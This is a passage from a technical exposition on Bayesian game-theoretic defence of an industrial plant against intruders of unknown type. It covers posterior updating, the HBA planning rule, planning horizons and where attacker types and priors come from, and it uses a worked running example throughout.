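The theorem sets no date for this, which is a problem for a defender who faces a short intrusion. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a bound on the errors along the way. The defender's overall forecast is an average of the types' forecasts. It therefore gives the actual course of play at least $w$ times the probability that the true type gives it, where $w$ is the true type's prior. This limits how far the defender can fall behind someone who knew the type from the start. If $\xi_t(a)$ is the defender's probability for action $a$ in round $t$ and $\mu_t(a)$ is the true one, then

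$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(\sqrt{\xi_t(a)} - \sqrt{\mu_t(a)}\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

For the aggressive attacker, whose prior is 0.2, the total expected error is at most ln 5, about 1.6. In the first round the defender expects a strike with probability 0.28, but the true probability is 0.6, an error of 0.11 on this scale. The bound allows about 15 rounds of errors that large. Doubling the number of equally likely types raises the bound by only 0.7.

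But the bound limits the total error, not when it occurs, and a short intrusion may consist entirely of the early rounds, when the error is large. Each round of play by an aggressive attacker multiplies the odds in favour of the true type by about 1.47 on average. At that rate, the defender needs roughly 11 rounds to go from a probability of 0.2 to 0.95. Under monitoring, the plant lasts just over 3 rounds against this attacker, so the game will usually end before the defender is sure. Isolation extends the plant's survival to about 17 rounds.

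Learning is much faster when the types make sharply different predictions. Albrecht and colleagues tested the product posterior in 78 simple two-player games, with ten hypothesised types, including the true one. The learning player usually identified the true type in fewer than 20 rounds, and often in just three to five. Many of these types were deterministic, and a single unexpected action rules out a deterministic type. A defender might learn about as quickly if, say, only one known group ever used a particular tool.

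### Predicting an attacker without identifying the type

Even in an endless game, a defender may predict the attacker's actions correctly and never identify its type. Albrecht and colleagues show this with two types that cooperate as long as the other player does. The types differ only in how likely they are to turn permanently hostile each time the other player fails to cooperate, with a probability of 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

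In a plant, these could be two types of intruder that only probe until the defender isolates the network. Each isolation has a 10 per cent chance of provoking one type to strike in every round from then on, and a 50 per cent chance of provoking the other. Suppose both types have a prior of 0.5 and the first isolation provokes the intruder. The posterior for the more easily provoked type becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Since either type would now strike in every round, no later action can tell them apart. The posterior stays at 0.83, even though the defender predicts every later strike correctly.

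If the defender never isolates the network, the posterior stays at 0.5. The defender's predictions are again perfect, because both types keep probing. But the defender learns nothing about how the intruder would react to isolation, which a defender considering isolation would want to know. The theorem covers only futures that can follow from what the defender actually does.

Two attackers with similar habits are a milder case. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys how observers learn about behaviour, such as how customers learn whether a firm reliably makes an effort. The results require the behaviour to be "statistically identified", meaning that no other behaviour produces the same pattern of observable signals. If this holds, observers who gave the behaviour some probability at the start cannot think it unlikely in many periods while the firm keeps it up.

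Similar but not identical habits meet this requirement, but the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose one attacker strikes with probability 0.20 and another with probability 0.25, and the defender starts with even odds. If the second attacker is present, the defender needs about 400 rounds on average to assign that attacker a probability of 0.95. If the second attacker is instead the running example's aggressive attacker, who strikes with probability 0.6, this takes about 8 rounds. The longer delay does little harm to the defender's forecasts, because the predicted probability of a strike is wrong by at most 0.05 in the meantime.

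A resemblance between types is more dangerous when it ends suddenly. Suppose one type probes forever, and another probes for 30 rounds and then strikes in every round. After 30 probes, the posterior still equals the prior, and the first strike then reveals the attacker's type. The theorem holds in this game too, but the defender learns the type only when the damage may already have happened. An attacker may also create such a resemblance on purpose.

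The guarantee is harder to obtain when the attacker is also learning, because the attacker then chooses a best response to beliefs about the defender, and that response may not be among the strategies the defender has considered. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) proves that there are very simple games of incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) avoids the problem with a class of strategies rich enough to include best responses to beliefs about that same class. It does this by giving all the players access to a common "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programmes that can themselves consult it. A plant's defender has no such device and can only try to include the learning attacker's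 actual programme among the strategies considered.

### Types that change at random

The product posterior can fail if the attacker's type is redrawn at random at each step. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two equally likely types, one that always takes action A and one that always takes action B. Once both actions have occurred, each type has given zero probability to one of them, so both products are zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, which leaves the defender with no posterior. This could happen at a plant if two intruders shared a stolen password and one only probed the system while the other only attacked it.

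That failure is easy to notice. In the running example, neither type rules out any action, so the product posterior would always be defined, but it might be wrong. If the attacker's type were drawn afresh at each step, with cautious and aggressive equally likely, strikes would make up 40 per cent of the actions, and the odds on the aggressive type would grow by about 2 per cent per step. The defender would eventually become almost certain that the attacker is aggressive and expect strikes 60 per cent of the time.

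The sum posterior works well for the A-only and B-only types. Each action adds 1 to one type's sum and nothing to the other's, so the sums count how often each type has acted. With equal priors, the posterior approaches the true probabilities of one half each.

The sum posterior gives the wrong probabilities when more than one type could have taken the same action. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, the attacker always has the type that takes only action A. The defender's list also includes a type that chooses A and B with equal probability. Each round adds 1 to the true type's sum and 0.5 to the other's. With equal priors, the posterior is therefore 2/3 and 1/3 after every round, although the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The product posterior would halve the wrong type's likelihood each round, so that type's probability would soon be negligible.

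Two quantities determine whether the sum posterior is reliable. The average overlap measures how far several types could have taken the same observed actions. With $m$ types on the list, it is

$$AO_j(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \big[\text{at least two types could have taken } a_j^\tau\big]\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\theta_j} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j)$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The average stochasticity measures how much the types randomise:

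$$AS_j(H^t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\theta_j} \frac{1 - \max_{a} \pi_j(H^\tau, a, \theta_j)}{1 - 1/|A_j|}$$

Here $|A_j|$ is the number of actions available to the attacker. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Albrecht and colleagues state that if both go to zero as the game continues, the sum posterior converges to the true type distribution, whether it is pure or mixed. Every action then identifies a single type, so adding up the probabilities amounts to counting how often each type occurs.

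When types are redrawn, the theorem holds only if the priors are equal, a condition missing from its statement. The proof is based only on how fast the likelihoods grow. If the defender gave the A-only type a prior of 0.8 and the two types then acted equally often, their sums would be equal and the posterior would remain near 0.8 and 0.2. When the type is fixed, the prior causes no lasting error because only the true type's sum keeps growing.

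In the second example, the overlap is 0.75 and the stochasticity is 0.5. In the running example, after strike, strike and probe, the overlap is about 0.47 and the stochasticity about 0.6, so the sum posterior of 0.25 comes with no guarantee. If the attacker were always aggressive and the game never ended, the sum posterior would settle at about 0.23, hardly above the prior of 0.2.

Albrecht and colleagues defend the two conditions on practical grounds. Learning agents usually experiment at first and then settle on the actions that work best, so their randomness fades. The designer can also keep overlap low by leaving out types that behave almost identically, which waste computing time anyway. In their simulation, three learning types began to reduce their experimentation after 1,000 steps and stopped it after 2,000. Few intrusions give a defender that many observations. An attacker who randomises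 to stay unpredictable may never stop, in which case the stochasticity doesn't go to zero.

*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) approaches redrawn types differently. The same players meet repeatedly and learn from data generated by a fixed but unknown joint distribution. In each round they play an equilibrium that reflects their current posteriors and their aversion to risk. The model therefore keeps the equilibrium assumption that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wanted to avoid.

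### Several attackers at once

A defender facing more than one attacker can calculate a posterior for each and multiply them to get the probability of any combination of types. This works only if the attackers' types are independent. Suppose two intruders use two accounts, one to probe and the other to strike, and swap roles at random. Each account strikes half the time. A defender who applies the sum posterior to each account separately assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including a double strike, which never happens.

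Albrecht and colleagues propose the correlated posterior for such cases. It multiplies the probabilities across attackers within each round, then adds the results over the rounds:

$$\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid H^t) = \eta\, P(\theta_{-i}) \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ is one combination of the attackers' types and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. With equal priors, this posterior gives 0.5 to each of the two combinations that occur. It converges to the true distribution under the same overlap and stochasticity conditions as the sum posterior, and the convergence proof leaves out the prior in the same way.

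A correlated posterior takes more computation than separate posteriors because the defender has to track every combination of types. For five attackers with four possible types each, it needs 1,024 sums, compared with 20 for separate posteriors. The defender can save some time by calculating each type's action probability once per round and reusing it in every combination.

### A change of operator

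When one intruder works for weeks and then hands over to another, the attacker's type is neither fixed nor redrawn at random at every step. Suppose the defender in the running example sees 20 probes from a cautious operator, and then an aggressive one takes over and strikes three times. After the 20 probes, the product posterior assigns almost all the probability to the cautious type, and after the three strikes it still gives the aggressive type a probability of only about 6 in a million. The odds would return to even only after 14 strikes in a row, which a monitored plant has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of surviving.

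The sum posterior does better, at 0.13, but it gives the first probe as much weight as the latest strike. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore use temporally reweighted posteriors, which give recent actions more weight:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{\xi=1}^{t} f(\xi)\; \pi_j\big(H^{t-\xi}, a_j^{t-\xi}, \theta_j\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is how many rounds ago the action took place, and the time weight $f$ never increases with age. One simple choice is $f(\xi) = \max[0,\; a - b(\xi-1)^c]$. With the values that Albrecht used for human opponents ($a = 10$, $b = 0.05$, $c = 3$), the latest action has a weight of 10, the sixth latest has 3.75, and anything older has none. After the handover in the example, this weighting raises the probability of the aggressive type to 0.23. The prior of 0.2 still limits that probability, because the time-weighted posterior uses a weighted sum and has the same ceiling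 of 0.43 as the posterior with the unweighted sum.

Albrecht tested the method on 427 visitors to a science exhibition, who played 20-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA with reweighted beliefs won 54 per cent of the time. A method that predicted people's moves from the overall frequency of their past actions won 44 per cent, though the two methods' total payoffs did not differ significantly. Albrecht attributes the higher win rate to faster recognition of changed behaviour, and estimates that people switched types about every 2.5 rounds. But that estimate comes from the reweighted posterior, which depends so heavily on recent actions that a chance run of moves can look like a change of type.

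A simulation isolates the effect of the weighting better. Two players collected food on a grid, and one changed type every 10 to 20 steps. With reweighted beliefs, the other player earned significantly more per step than with a product posterior, even one that used only the nine most recent events, and did as well as a version that always knew the correct type. The changing player's types followed fixed rules, such as heading for the nearest food, which suits a method based on sums. Attackers who randomise as much as those in the running example would be harder to track.

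A defender who expects a handover can also build it into a single type and keep the product posterior. Suppose this type starts out cautious and has a 5 per cent chance of handing over to the aggressive operator before each round. The handover is hidden, but the programme can calculate from the history how likely it is to have happened and adjust its strike probability to match. After the 20 probes and three strikes, the probability that the aggressive operator is in control is about 0.80. The theorem for fixed types applies again because the programme never changes, but the defender has to guess in advance how both operators behave and how often one replaces the other.

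## How the defender chooses an action

After two strikes and a probe, the defender in the running example gives the aggressive type a probability of 0.53. Whether the defender should monitor the network or isolate it depends on this probability, each action's payoff and risks, and how much of the game is left. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose making this choice with Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a rule that combines Harsanyi's Bayesian games with Bellman's equation.

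### Deriving the rule

Albrecht starts from the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, written for a single state of a stochastic Bayesian game. After history $H^t$, in state $s^t$, the strategy of player $i$ with type $\theta_i$ must maximise

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \Upsilon(t, \theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i) \sum_{a \in A} u_i(s^t, a, \theta_i) \prod_{k \in N} \pi_k(H^t, a_k, \theta_k)$$

This is the equilibrium condition for Bayesian games, with strategies that can now depend on the history. The inner sum averages over joint actions, and the outer sum averages over the other players' types, using the type distribution $\Upsilon$. A plant's defender can't use the formula as it stands because they don't know $\Upsilon$. The formula also includes only the current round's payoff, so it leaves out the risk that the plant will not be running in the next round.

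HBA makes three changes:

1. The posterior over the hypothesised types replaces the type distribution.
2. A long-term value, built like the one in Bellman's equation, replaces the immediate payoff.
3. The player simply picks the action with the highest value, and does not look for strategies that suit everyone at once.

The result is a pair of equations that refer to each other:

$$E_s^{a_i}(\hat H) = \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid H^t) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\hat H, a_{-i}, \theta_{-i})\; Q_s^{(a_i, a_{-i})}(\hat H)$$

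$$Q_s^{a}(\hat H) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s') \Big[ u_i(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a_i} E_{s'}^{a_i}\big(\langle \hat H, a, s' \rangle\big) \Big]$$

$E$ is the expected long-term payoff of the player's own action $a_i$, before the others' actions are known. $Q$ is the expected long-term payoff of a joint action. $\pi_{-i}$ is the probability that the other players choose the actions $a_{-i}$, which is the product of their individual probabilities. $H^t$ is the actual history, and $\hat H$ is that history plus an imagined continuation. Each use of the second equation adds one more round to the continuation, which ends at a terminal state or, in practice, when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, called the horizon.

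In each round, the defender then does the following:

1. Calculate the posterior from the actual history.
2. Calculate $E$ for every available action.
3. Take the action with the highest value, choosing at random if several tie.

The defender adds the attacker's action and the new state to the history and starts again.

The attacker's strategies in these equations take the imagined history as input, so the plan includes how each type would react to the defender's future moves. For example, the intruders from the previous section only probe until the defender isolates the network. A defender considering isolation would see the strikes it might provoke later in the same branch.

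### A best response for one player

HBA computes one player's best response to that player's own beliefs, without requiring anything of the other players. This suits a plant's operator, who controls only the defence. HBA's first equation comes from an equilibrium, but HBA is not itself an equilibrium because it does not assign strategies to all the players.

Albrecht's main objection to using an equilibrium is that it assumes rational opponents, but Albrecht also gives several others. A game may have more than one equilibrium, and the players may settle on a poor one. A Nash equilibrium also need not prescribe sensible actions for situations that it rules out, so a defender has little guidance once an attacker does something unexpected. And players who start with different priors may learn a stable pattern of play that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Albrecht applies the same arguments to the equilibrium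 concepts that economists use for games over time.

In exchange, the defender gives up the guarantee available in Shapley's zero-sum games, where an optimal strategy secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does. HBA's estimates are only as good as its list of types and its posterior. Albrecht and colleagues accept that they do not know in advance how well HBA will perform. In their view, its advantage is that a player can use it at once, in games too complex to solve for every player.

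Albrecht and Ramamoorthy state two guarantees for opponents with fixed types that are on the list. The first is that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if all the players use HBA, which is of little use against an attacker who has no reason to use it. The second is that HBA is optimal against any opponent who always learns the same thing from the same history. They argue that HBA eventually identifies the opponent's type, but their later example of two types that differ only in how easily they turn hostile undermines this argument, because the player may never find out which of the two it faces. Even if the player does find out, it may be too late, because knowing the attacker's type does not help once the plant has reached Hazard.

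### Looking ahead in the running example

With $\gamma = 1$, future payoffs count in full, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The defender assigns probability 0.471 to the cautious type and 0.529 to the aggressive type, and so expects a strike with probability 0.412.

With one round left, monitoring earns 2 against the cautious attacker and 0 against the aggressive one, which averages 0.94. Isolating earns 0.84 and 0.52, which averages 0.67, so the defender should monitor.

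With two rounds left, the defender must also consider whether the plant will survive the first. Under monitoring, half of all strikes cause Hazard, so the plant survives with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.412 = 0.794. Under isolation, it survives with probability 0.959. A plant that survives has one round left, worth 0.941. Monitoring is therefore worth 0.941 + 0.794 × 0.941 = 1.69, and isolation is worth 0.671 + 0.959 × 0.941 = 1.57.

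With three rounds left, surviving is worth 1.689. Monitoring comes to 0.941 + 0.794 × 1.689 = 2.28 and isolating to 0.671 + 0.959 × 1.689 = 2.29, so the defender switches to isolating. The defender's beliefs are the same in all three calculations. The choice changes only because surviving is now worth more, and isolating makes it more likely.

The modeller's choice of horizon and discount factor can therefore affect which action is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, monitoring would still be slightly better at three rounds, at 2.09 against 2.06.

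### Planning with a posterior that never changes

In the first of HBA's two equations, the attacker's strategies depend on the imagined history $\hat H$, but the posterior depends on the actual history $H^t$. The defender revises the posterior after every real round but ignores these future revisions when planning. In the calculation above, the probability of the aggressive type therefore stayed at 0.529 in every imagined round, even on a branch where the attacker had just struck again.

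A defender could instead update the posterior along each branch by using $\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid \hat H)$ in the equation. After an imagined strike, the probability of the aggressive type would rise to 0.77, and with one round left the defender would isolate. After an imagined probe, it would fall to 0.36, and the defender would monitor. The table compares the two ways of planning from the same initial posterior.

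| Rounds left | Fixed posterior: monitor | Fixed posterior: isolate | Updated posterior: monitor | Updated posterior: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 2.87 | 3.36 | 3.38 |

With three rounds left, the defender who updates keeps monitoring. With four rounds left, that defender also isolates, so in this example a defender who keeps the posterior fixed switches one round too early. This mistake reduces the defender's expected payoff by 0.07, or just under 3 per cent.

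Most of the difference comes from how the two planners treat the attacker's type over time. The attacker keeps one type throughout the game, but a defender using a fixed posterior expects a strike with probability 0.412 in every future round, as if chance drew a new type each time. A cautious attacker leaves a monitored plant running more often than an aggressive one does, so a monitoring defender who reaches a later round is more likely to be facing the cautious attacker, against whom monitoring has a high payoff. If the defender commits in advance to monitoring for all three rounds, the plan earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.42 against the cautious attacker and nothing against the aggressive one, so it is worth 0.471 × 5.42 = 2.55. Isolating once and then monitoring twice is worth 2.42. A defender using the fixed posterior would value these plans at 2.28 and 2.29 respectively, and so would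 wrongly prefer to isolate first.

The rest of the difference comes from adapting to what the attacker does. Adapting adds 0.07 to the value of monitoring first and 0.13 to the value of isolating first. It adds more to isolating because an isolated plant is more likely to survive long enough for the defender to use what it learned in the first round.

Both actions reveal the same amount here, since the defender sees every probe and strike either way. The fixed posterior does more harm when one action reveals more than another. Suppose that one round remains, and that the defender can first set up a decoy server at a loss of 0.2. An aggressive attacker always breaks into the decoy and a cautious one never does, so the defender would then know which action to take. The last round would be worth 0.471 × 2 + 0.529 × 0.52 = 1.22 instead of 0.94, a gain of 0.28 that exceeds the loss. With a fixed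 posterior, however, the defender's beliefs inside the plan are the same whether or not the attacker breaks into the decoy. HBA in this form assigns no value to what an action will reveal, so the decoy appears only to lose 0.2 and the defender never sets it up.

The original definition has this fault. It appears in the 2013 paper, the technical report, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2014 paper on convergence, and the thesis. In their later journal article, Albrecht and colleagues changed $H^t$ to $\hat H$ in the posterior. They point out that HBA then needs no separate instruction to explore, because planning already accounts for how each action will affect the player's beliefs. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (2020) still uses the original form, with the posterior of the actual history. Anyone who applies HBA to a security problem should check which version they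 have.

Even the corrected version accounts for the value of information only if the horizon is long enough for the defender to use that information and the attacker's true type is on the list. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that deliberate exploration may still be worthwhile when either condition fails.

### Later planners

In reinforcement learning, "Bayes-adaptive" planning accounts for how the planner's beliefs will change as it learns. For a defender with a fixed list of types, the problem becomes a POMDP in which the attacker's type is the hidden part of the state. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, arrange such planners on a single scale. A planner looks ahead $n$ rounds while updating its beliefs along each branch, then $m$ rounds with its beliefs held fixed, and uses a quick estimate for all later rounds. If $n$ is infinite, the plan is exact.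 If $n$ is zero and $m$ is infinite, the planner uses a fixed posterior, like the original HBA, which Zhu and Lin say falls short of the best plan because it ignores future belief changes. A defender with limited computing time can update beliefs in the first few rounds of the plan, where the updates matter most to the next action, and hold them fixed after that.

Another shortcut is to work out the best plan against each type separately, then average each action's values across the types, weighted by the current posterior. This takes little computation when there are few types, but it assumes that the defender will know the attacker's type from the next round onwards. With three rounds left in the running example, it values monitoring at 2.92 and isolating at 2.93, although no plan the defender could actually follow is worth more than 2.62. It would also reject the decoy, because it assumes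 that the defender will learn the type without it.

Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on a task in which one agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without hitting the others, whose goals it does not know. Some of the other agents deliberately chased it. The smallest version had two agents and 930 states, and the largest had 50 agents and about $10^{145}$ states. As the task grew, the more thorough planners became unusable one after another. Among the rest, a very simple planner did well in most cases. It ruled out every move that could lead to a collision on the next step, then took the shortest route among the remaining moves. But it could get stuck forever behind an agent that had stopped in its way, until Zhu and Lin added a rule for going around. Similarly, a defender who rules out every risky action may end up with a safe plant that produces very little.

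Some planners add a bonus to any action that reduces uncertainty, and the modeller has to decide how large the bonus should be. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) avoids this choice by valuing information only for how much it improves performance on the task, as in the calculation for the decoy.

### How fast the plan grows

The number of possible futures is a difficulty for all these planners. In the running example, each round offers two defences and two attacks, so every history in which the plant is still running can continue in four ways. There are 64 such continuations after three rounds, about a million after ten and about a trillion after twenty. In general, each round multiplies the number of futures by the number of joint actions and by the number of states each joint action can lead to.

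More types and more attackers make this worse. According to Zhu and Lin, a planner that lists everything separately has to consider on the order of

$$\Big( |A_i| \times \prod_{j \neq i} |\Theta_j| \times \prod_{j \neq i} |A_j| \Big)^{h}$$

cases for a horizon of $h$ rounds, where $|\Theta_j|$ is the number of hypothesised types for attacker $j$. With two defences and three attackers, each with five types and two actions, the number in brackets is 2 × 125 × 8 = 2,000. Three rounds then require eight billion cases.

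The defender can sometimes merge histories. In the running example, neither type reacts to the past, so the product posterior depends only on how many probes and how many strikes have occurred, not on their order. The defender can plan 20 rounds ahead by considering 210 combinations of these two numbers instead of a trillion histories. The saving shrinks when types react to the past. If one type strikes after the defender has monitored three times in a row, the planner must also track the defender's latest moves.

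Where merging is not possible, the defender usually plans over a short horizon. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes the choice of horizon as a trade-off between good decisions and feasible computation. In its repeated games, a player who looked far enough ahead could recognise that its opening moves were poor and steer the opponent back towards a better pattern. A plant's defender may not get the chance to recover from poor early moves, which makes a short horizon riskier.

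### Sampling possible futures

A planner can simulate some possible futures and average the results instead of listing every future. Albrecht used this method for the larger of the two original tests. Each simulated path starts from the current state. The planner usually chooses its own action according to its best estimates so far, but chooses at random one time in five to avoid overlooking alternatives. It draws the other players' actions using the posterior and the hypothesised types, and a simulator supplies the payoff and the next state. The planner then moves its estimate for that joint action part of the way towards the new result, and applies some of the correction to the estimates for earlier actions on the path.

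The work now grows only with the number of paths and their length. Albrecht's basic setting was three paths of up to 20 steps after each real move, or at most 60 simulated steps. Later work on a nuclear reactor system also uses a sampled version of HBA. According to *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), the same contrast holds for planning under partial observability in general, where planners that expand every branch with exact beliefs can handle only small problems, while those that simulate from an approximate belief can handle larger ones. Many simulation-based planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates the simulations on actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried.

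A sampled planner can draw the attacker's type once at the start of each path and keep it, so that each path reflects an attacker who doesn't change. Drawing a new type at every step from the same probabilities instead repeats the assumption behind the fixed posterior. Recent planners still do this. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), a paper on one spacecraft pursuing another, draws the opponent's policy again at every step of the search, choosing with equal probability from a short list. To credit an action for what it reveals about the attacker, a planner needs to keep the type fixed along each path and also keep separate estimates for different histories, because the best action after two strikes may not be the best after two probes, even if the plant is in the same state.

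Sampling can miss rare catastrophes, which is a particular problem in security. If an action leads to a catastrophe on one path in 1,000, a planner that simulates 100 paths will miss it about 90 per cent of the time and overrate the action. The modeller can make the simulator produce such events more often and reduce their weight to compensate, but has to know in advance which events to look for.

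### The original tests

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in games with the public and in a simulated foraging task. Neither was a test of security.

At the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition in London, 241 visitors played the Rock-Paper-Scissors matches described earlier, and 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each visitor played one match against HBA and one against a method based on the frequencies of past actions, in random order and without knowing which was which.

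HBA had only five hypothesised types for the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as a player who always cooperates and one who copies the opponent's last move. It planned ten rounds ahead, considering about a million continuations. In over 28 per cent of its games, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other method. A planner that looks only one round ahead would always defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff in that round whatever the other player does. Looking further ahead lets the planner take into account that an opponent who copies moves will cooperate in return.

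HBA's own payoffs did not differ significantly from the other method's, but the two players' combined payoff was significantly higher, so most of the benefit seems to have gone to the visitors. That is a good result for a robot in a nursing home, but a plant's defender does not want to make attackers better off. The planning formula, as Albrecht prints it, also adds up all the continuations and weights them only by the opponent's probabilities. This treats HBA's own later moves as equally likely, whereas the definition would choose the best ones, so the experiment is not an exact test of the rule derived above. Albrecht also acknowledges that the experiment did not always follow the established protocols for research on human behaviour.

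In the foraging task, players collected food on a grid. Each player and item had a level, and a group could pick up an item only if the players' combined levels were at least as high as the item's. Players scored the level of any item they helped to collect and lost 0.01 on every other step. The hardest version had three players and eight items on a 10 × 10 grid, and Albrecht ran it 1,000 times. HBA controlled one player. The other two followed simple rules with a limited field of view or used learning methods, and each had a 20 per cent chance of being "defective" and switching its behaviour at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's list contained only the simple rules with an unlimited view, so it included none of the true types.

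HBA still earned more than twice as much per step as any of the three alternative methods when it used the product posterior, and more than three times as much when it used the time-weighted posterior. It collected all the food in about 83 per cent of its games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the alternatives. An approximate list of types was good enough here, but the other players all wanted the food collected and were not trying to mislead anyone.

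Albrecht also had six people play all 1,000 games over seven days. They finished every game, and the best of them outperformed a version of HBA that was always given the other players' true types. Albrecht attributes this partly to people's much greater ability to plan. For this task, HBA simulated ten paths of up to 30 steps after each move, and having the true types could not make up for exploring so little of the future.

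## Where the types and priors come from, and what happens when they are wrong

HBA did well in the foraging task even though its list of types contained none of the true ones. But the other players were simple programmes, and Albrecht knew roughly how foragers behave. A plant's defender knows much less about intruders, who also gain by behaving in ways the defender hasn't listed. The defender still has to list some types and give each a prior before the first alarm.

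### Sources of types

Albrecht and colleagues leave open how to specify the types. An expert can write them by hand, or a programme can generate them from past data or from the description of the problem. An expert can include attackers nobody has seen yet, such as a gang that strikes only during a heatwave, but will miss any they don't think of.

Threat profiles give the expert somewhere to start. The American research organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, called ATT&CK. SCYTHE, a security company, counted 178 named groups and 59 campaigns in the edition of April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe the October edition, which added attacks on American water utilities. A profile records the techniques a group has used. It gives no probabilities for what the group would do after a given history, so the expert has to supply those. (The reactor model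 described in a later section starts from profiles of threat agents.)

Past incidents can suggest priors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, outsiders were behind 88 per cent of the attacks in the data and insiders behind 12 per cent. Organised crime accounted for 87 per cent of the outsiders and state-affiliated groups for 15 per cent.

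These shares would make a poor prior for a power plant. The two shares of outsiders add up to more than 100 per cent, so the categories overlap. The insiders include people who made honest mistakes. The data also come from many kinds of organisation and include only incidents that somebody noticed.

Albrecht and colleagues used three methods to generate types automatically from the game itself. One produces "leaders", which follow a fixed sequence of joint actions and punish an opponent who departs from it, along with two variants that react differently. The other two evolve strategies over many generations, either as decision trees that use the opponent's last three actions or as small neural networks that use both players' last two. The evolutionary process rewarded strategies for differing from the rest as well as for their payoffs, because otherwise the trees tended to become nearly identical.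 All three methods need the opponent's payoffs, so a defender would first have to guess what the attacker wants.

### Coarse and fine types

A defender could work with three coarse types (nation-state, criminal and insider) or with a separate type for each of the 178 groups. The longer list is a bigger problem for planning than for learning, because the defender has to predict what every type would do in every imagined round. For learning, if all types are equally likely at the start, Hutter's bound on the total forecasting error rises only from ln 3 (about 1.1) with three types to ln 178 (about 5.2) with 178. Many groups also use the same tools, so the defender would rarely be able to tell their types apart.

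Types can also be too coarse. Suppose half of all criminals behave like the running example's cautious attacker and half like the aggressive one. A modeller who gives the criminal type the average strike probability of 0.4 will be wrong by 0.2 in every round against either attacker, and more evidence will not correct the error. Attackers with the same label can also have different motives. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Verizon's 2025 report found that state-sponsored attackers had espionage as a motive in 74 per cent of incidents and money in 28 per cent.

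A coarse type can avoid this fault if its programme learns. Albrecht and colleagues point out that any set of types, together with the beliefs over them, is equivalent to a single type:

$$\pi_j(H^t, a_j, \hat\theta_j) = \sum_{\theta_j} \Pr(\theta_j \mid H^t)\, \pi_j(H^t, a_j, \theta_j)$$

The criminal type could therefore start at 0.4 and move towards 0.2 or 0.6 as probes and strikes come in. This shortens the list of types, but moves the computation into the programme rather than removing it.

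The game of the employee and the terrorist suggests sorting attackers into types by the right defence against them. Two employees may then need separate types, while a group working for a government and one working for money can share a type if the same defence is right against both after every history.

### How long the prior matters

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior matters even when evidence accumulates quickly, using the 78 two-player games mentioned earlier. Each player ranked a game's four outcomes from 1 to 4, and the players agreed on the best outcome in 21 of the games. The experiment compared ten ways of setting the prior. HBA played either 100 rounds against a generated type or 10,000 rounds against one of two learning players, which predicted HBA's next action from the frequencies of its past actions.

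The prior still affected HBA's average payoff at the end of the 10,000 rounds, although HBA usually identified the opponent's type within 20. Different priors led to different opening moves. The opponent adapted to those moves, HBA responded to the adaptation, and play settled into different patterns. Many of the payoff differences were statistically significant but small, at most 0.2 on the payoff scale of 1 to 4 in the examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot.

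Looking further ahead sometimes increased and sometimes reduced the effect of the prior. With a very short horizon, the types often looked alike, so HBA opened the same way whatever its prior. A moderately longer horizon revealed the differences between types, so the prior affected the opening. However, this horizon was still too short for HBA to recover from a bad opening. A deep enough horizon made recovery possible, which reduced the prior's effect.

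The running example shows a similar rise and fall. The table gives the best first action for two priors when future payoffs are counted without discounting and the plan accounts for belief updates.

| Rounds ahead | Prior of 0.2 for aggressive | Prior of 0.6 for aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor | Monitor |
| 4 | Monitor | Isolate |
| 20 | Isolate | Isolate |

The prior matters only at the middle horizon. At 20 rounds it stops mattering because so much of the game is left that keeping the plant running is worth more than the extra payoff from monitoring, whichever attacker is present. In the experiments, the prior stops mattering for a different reason.

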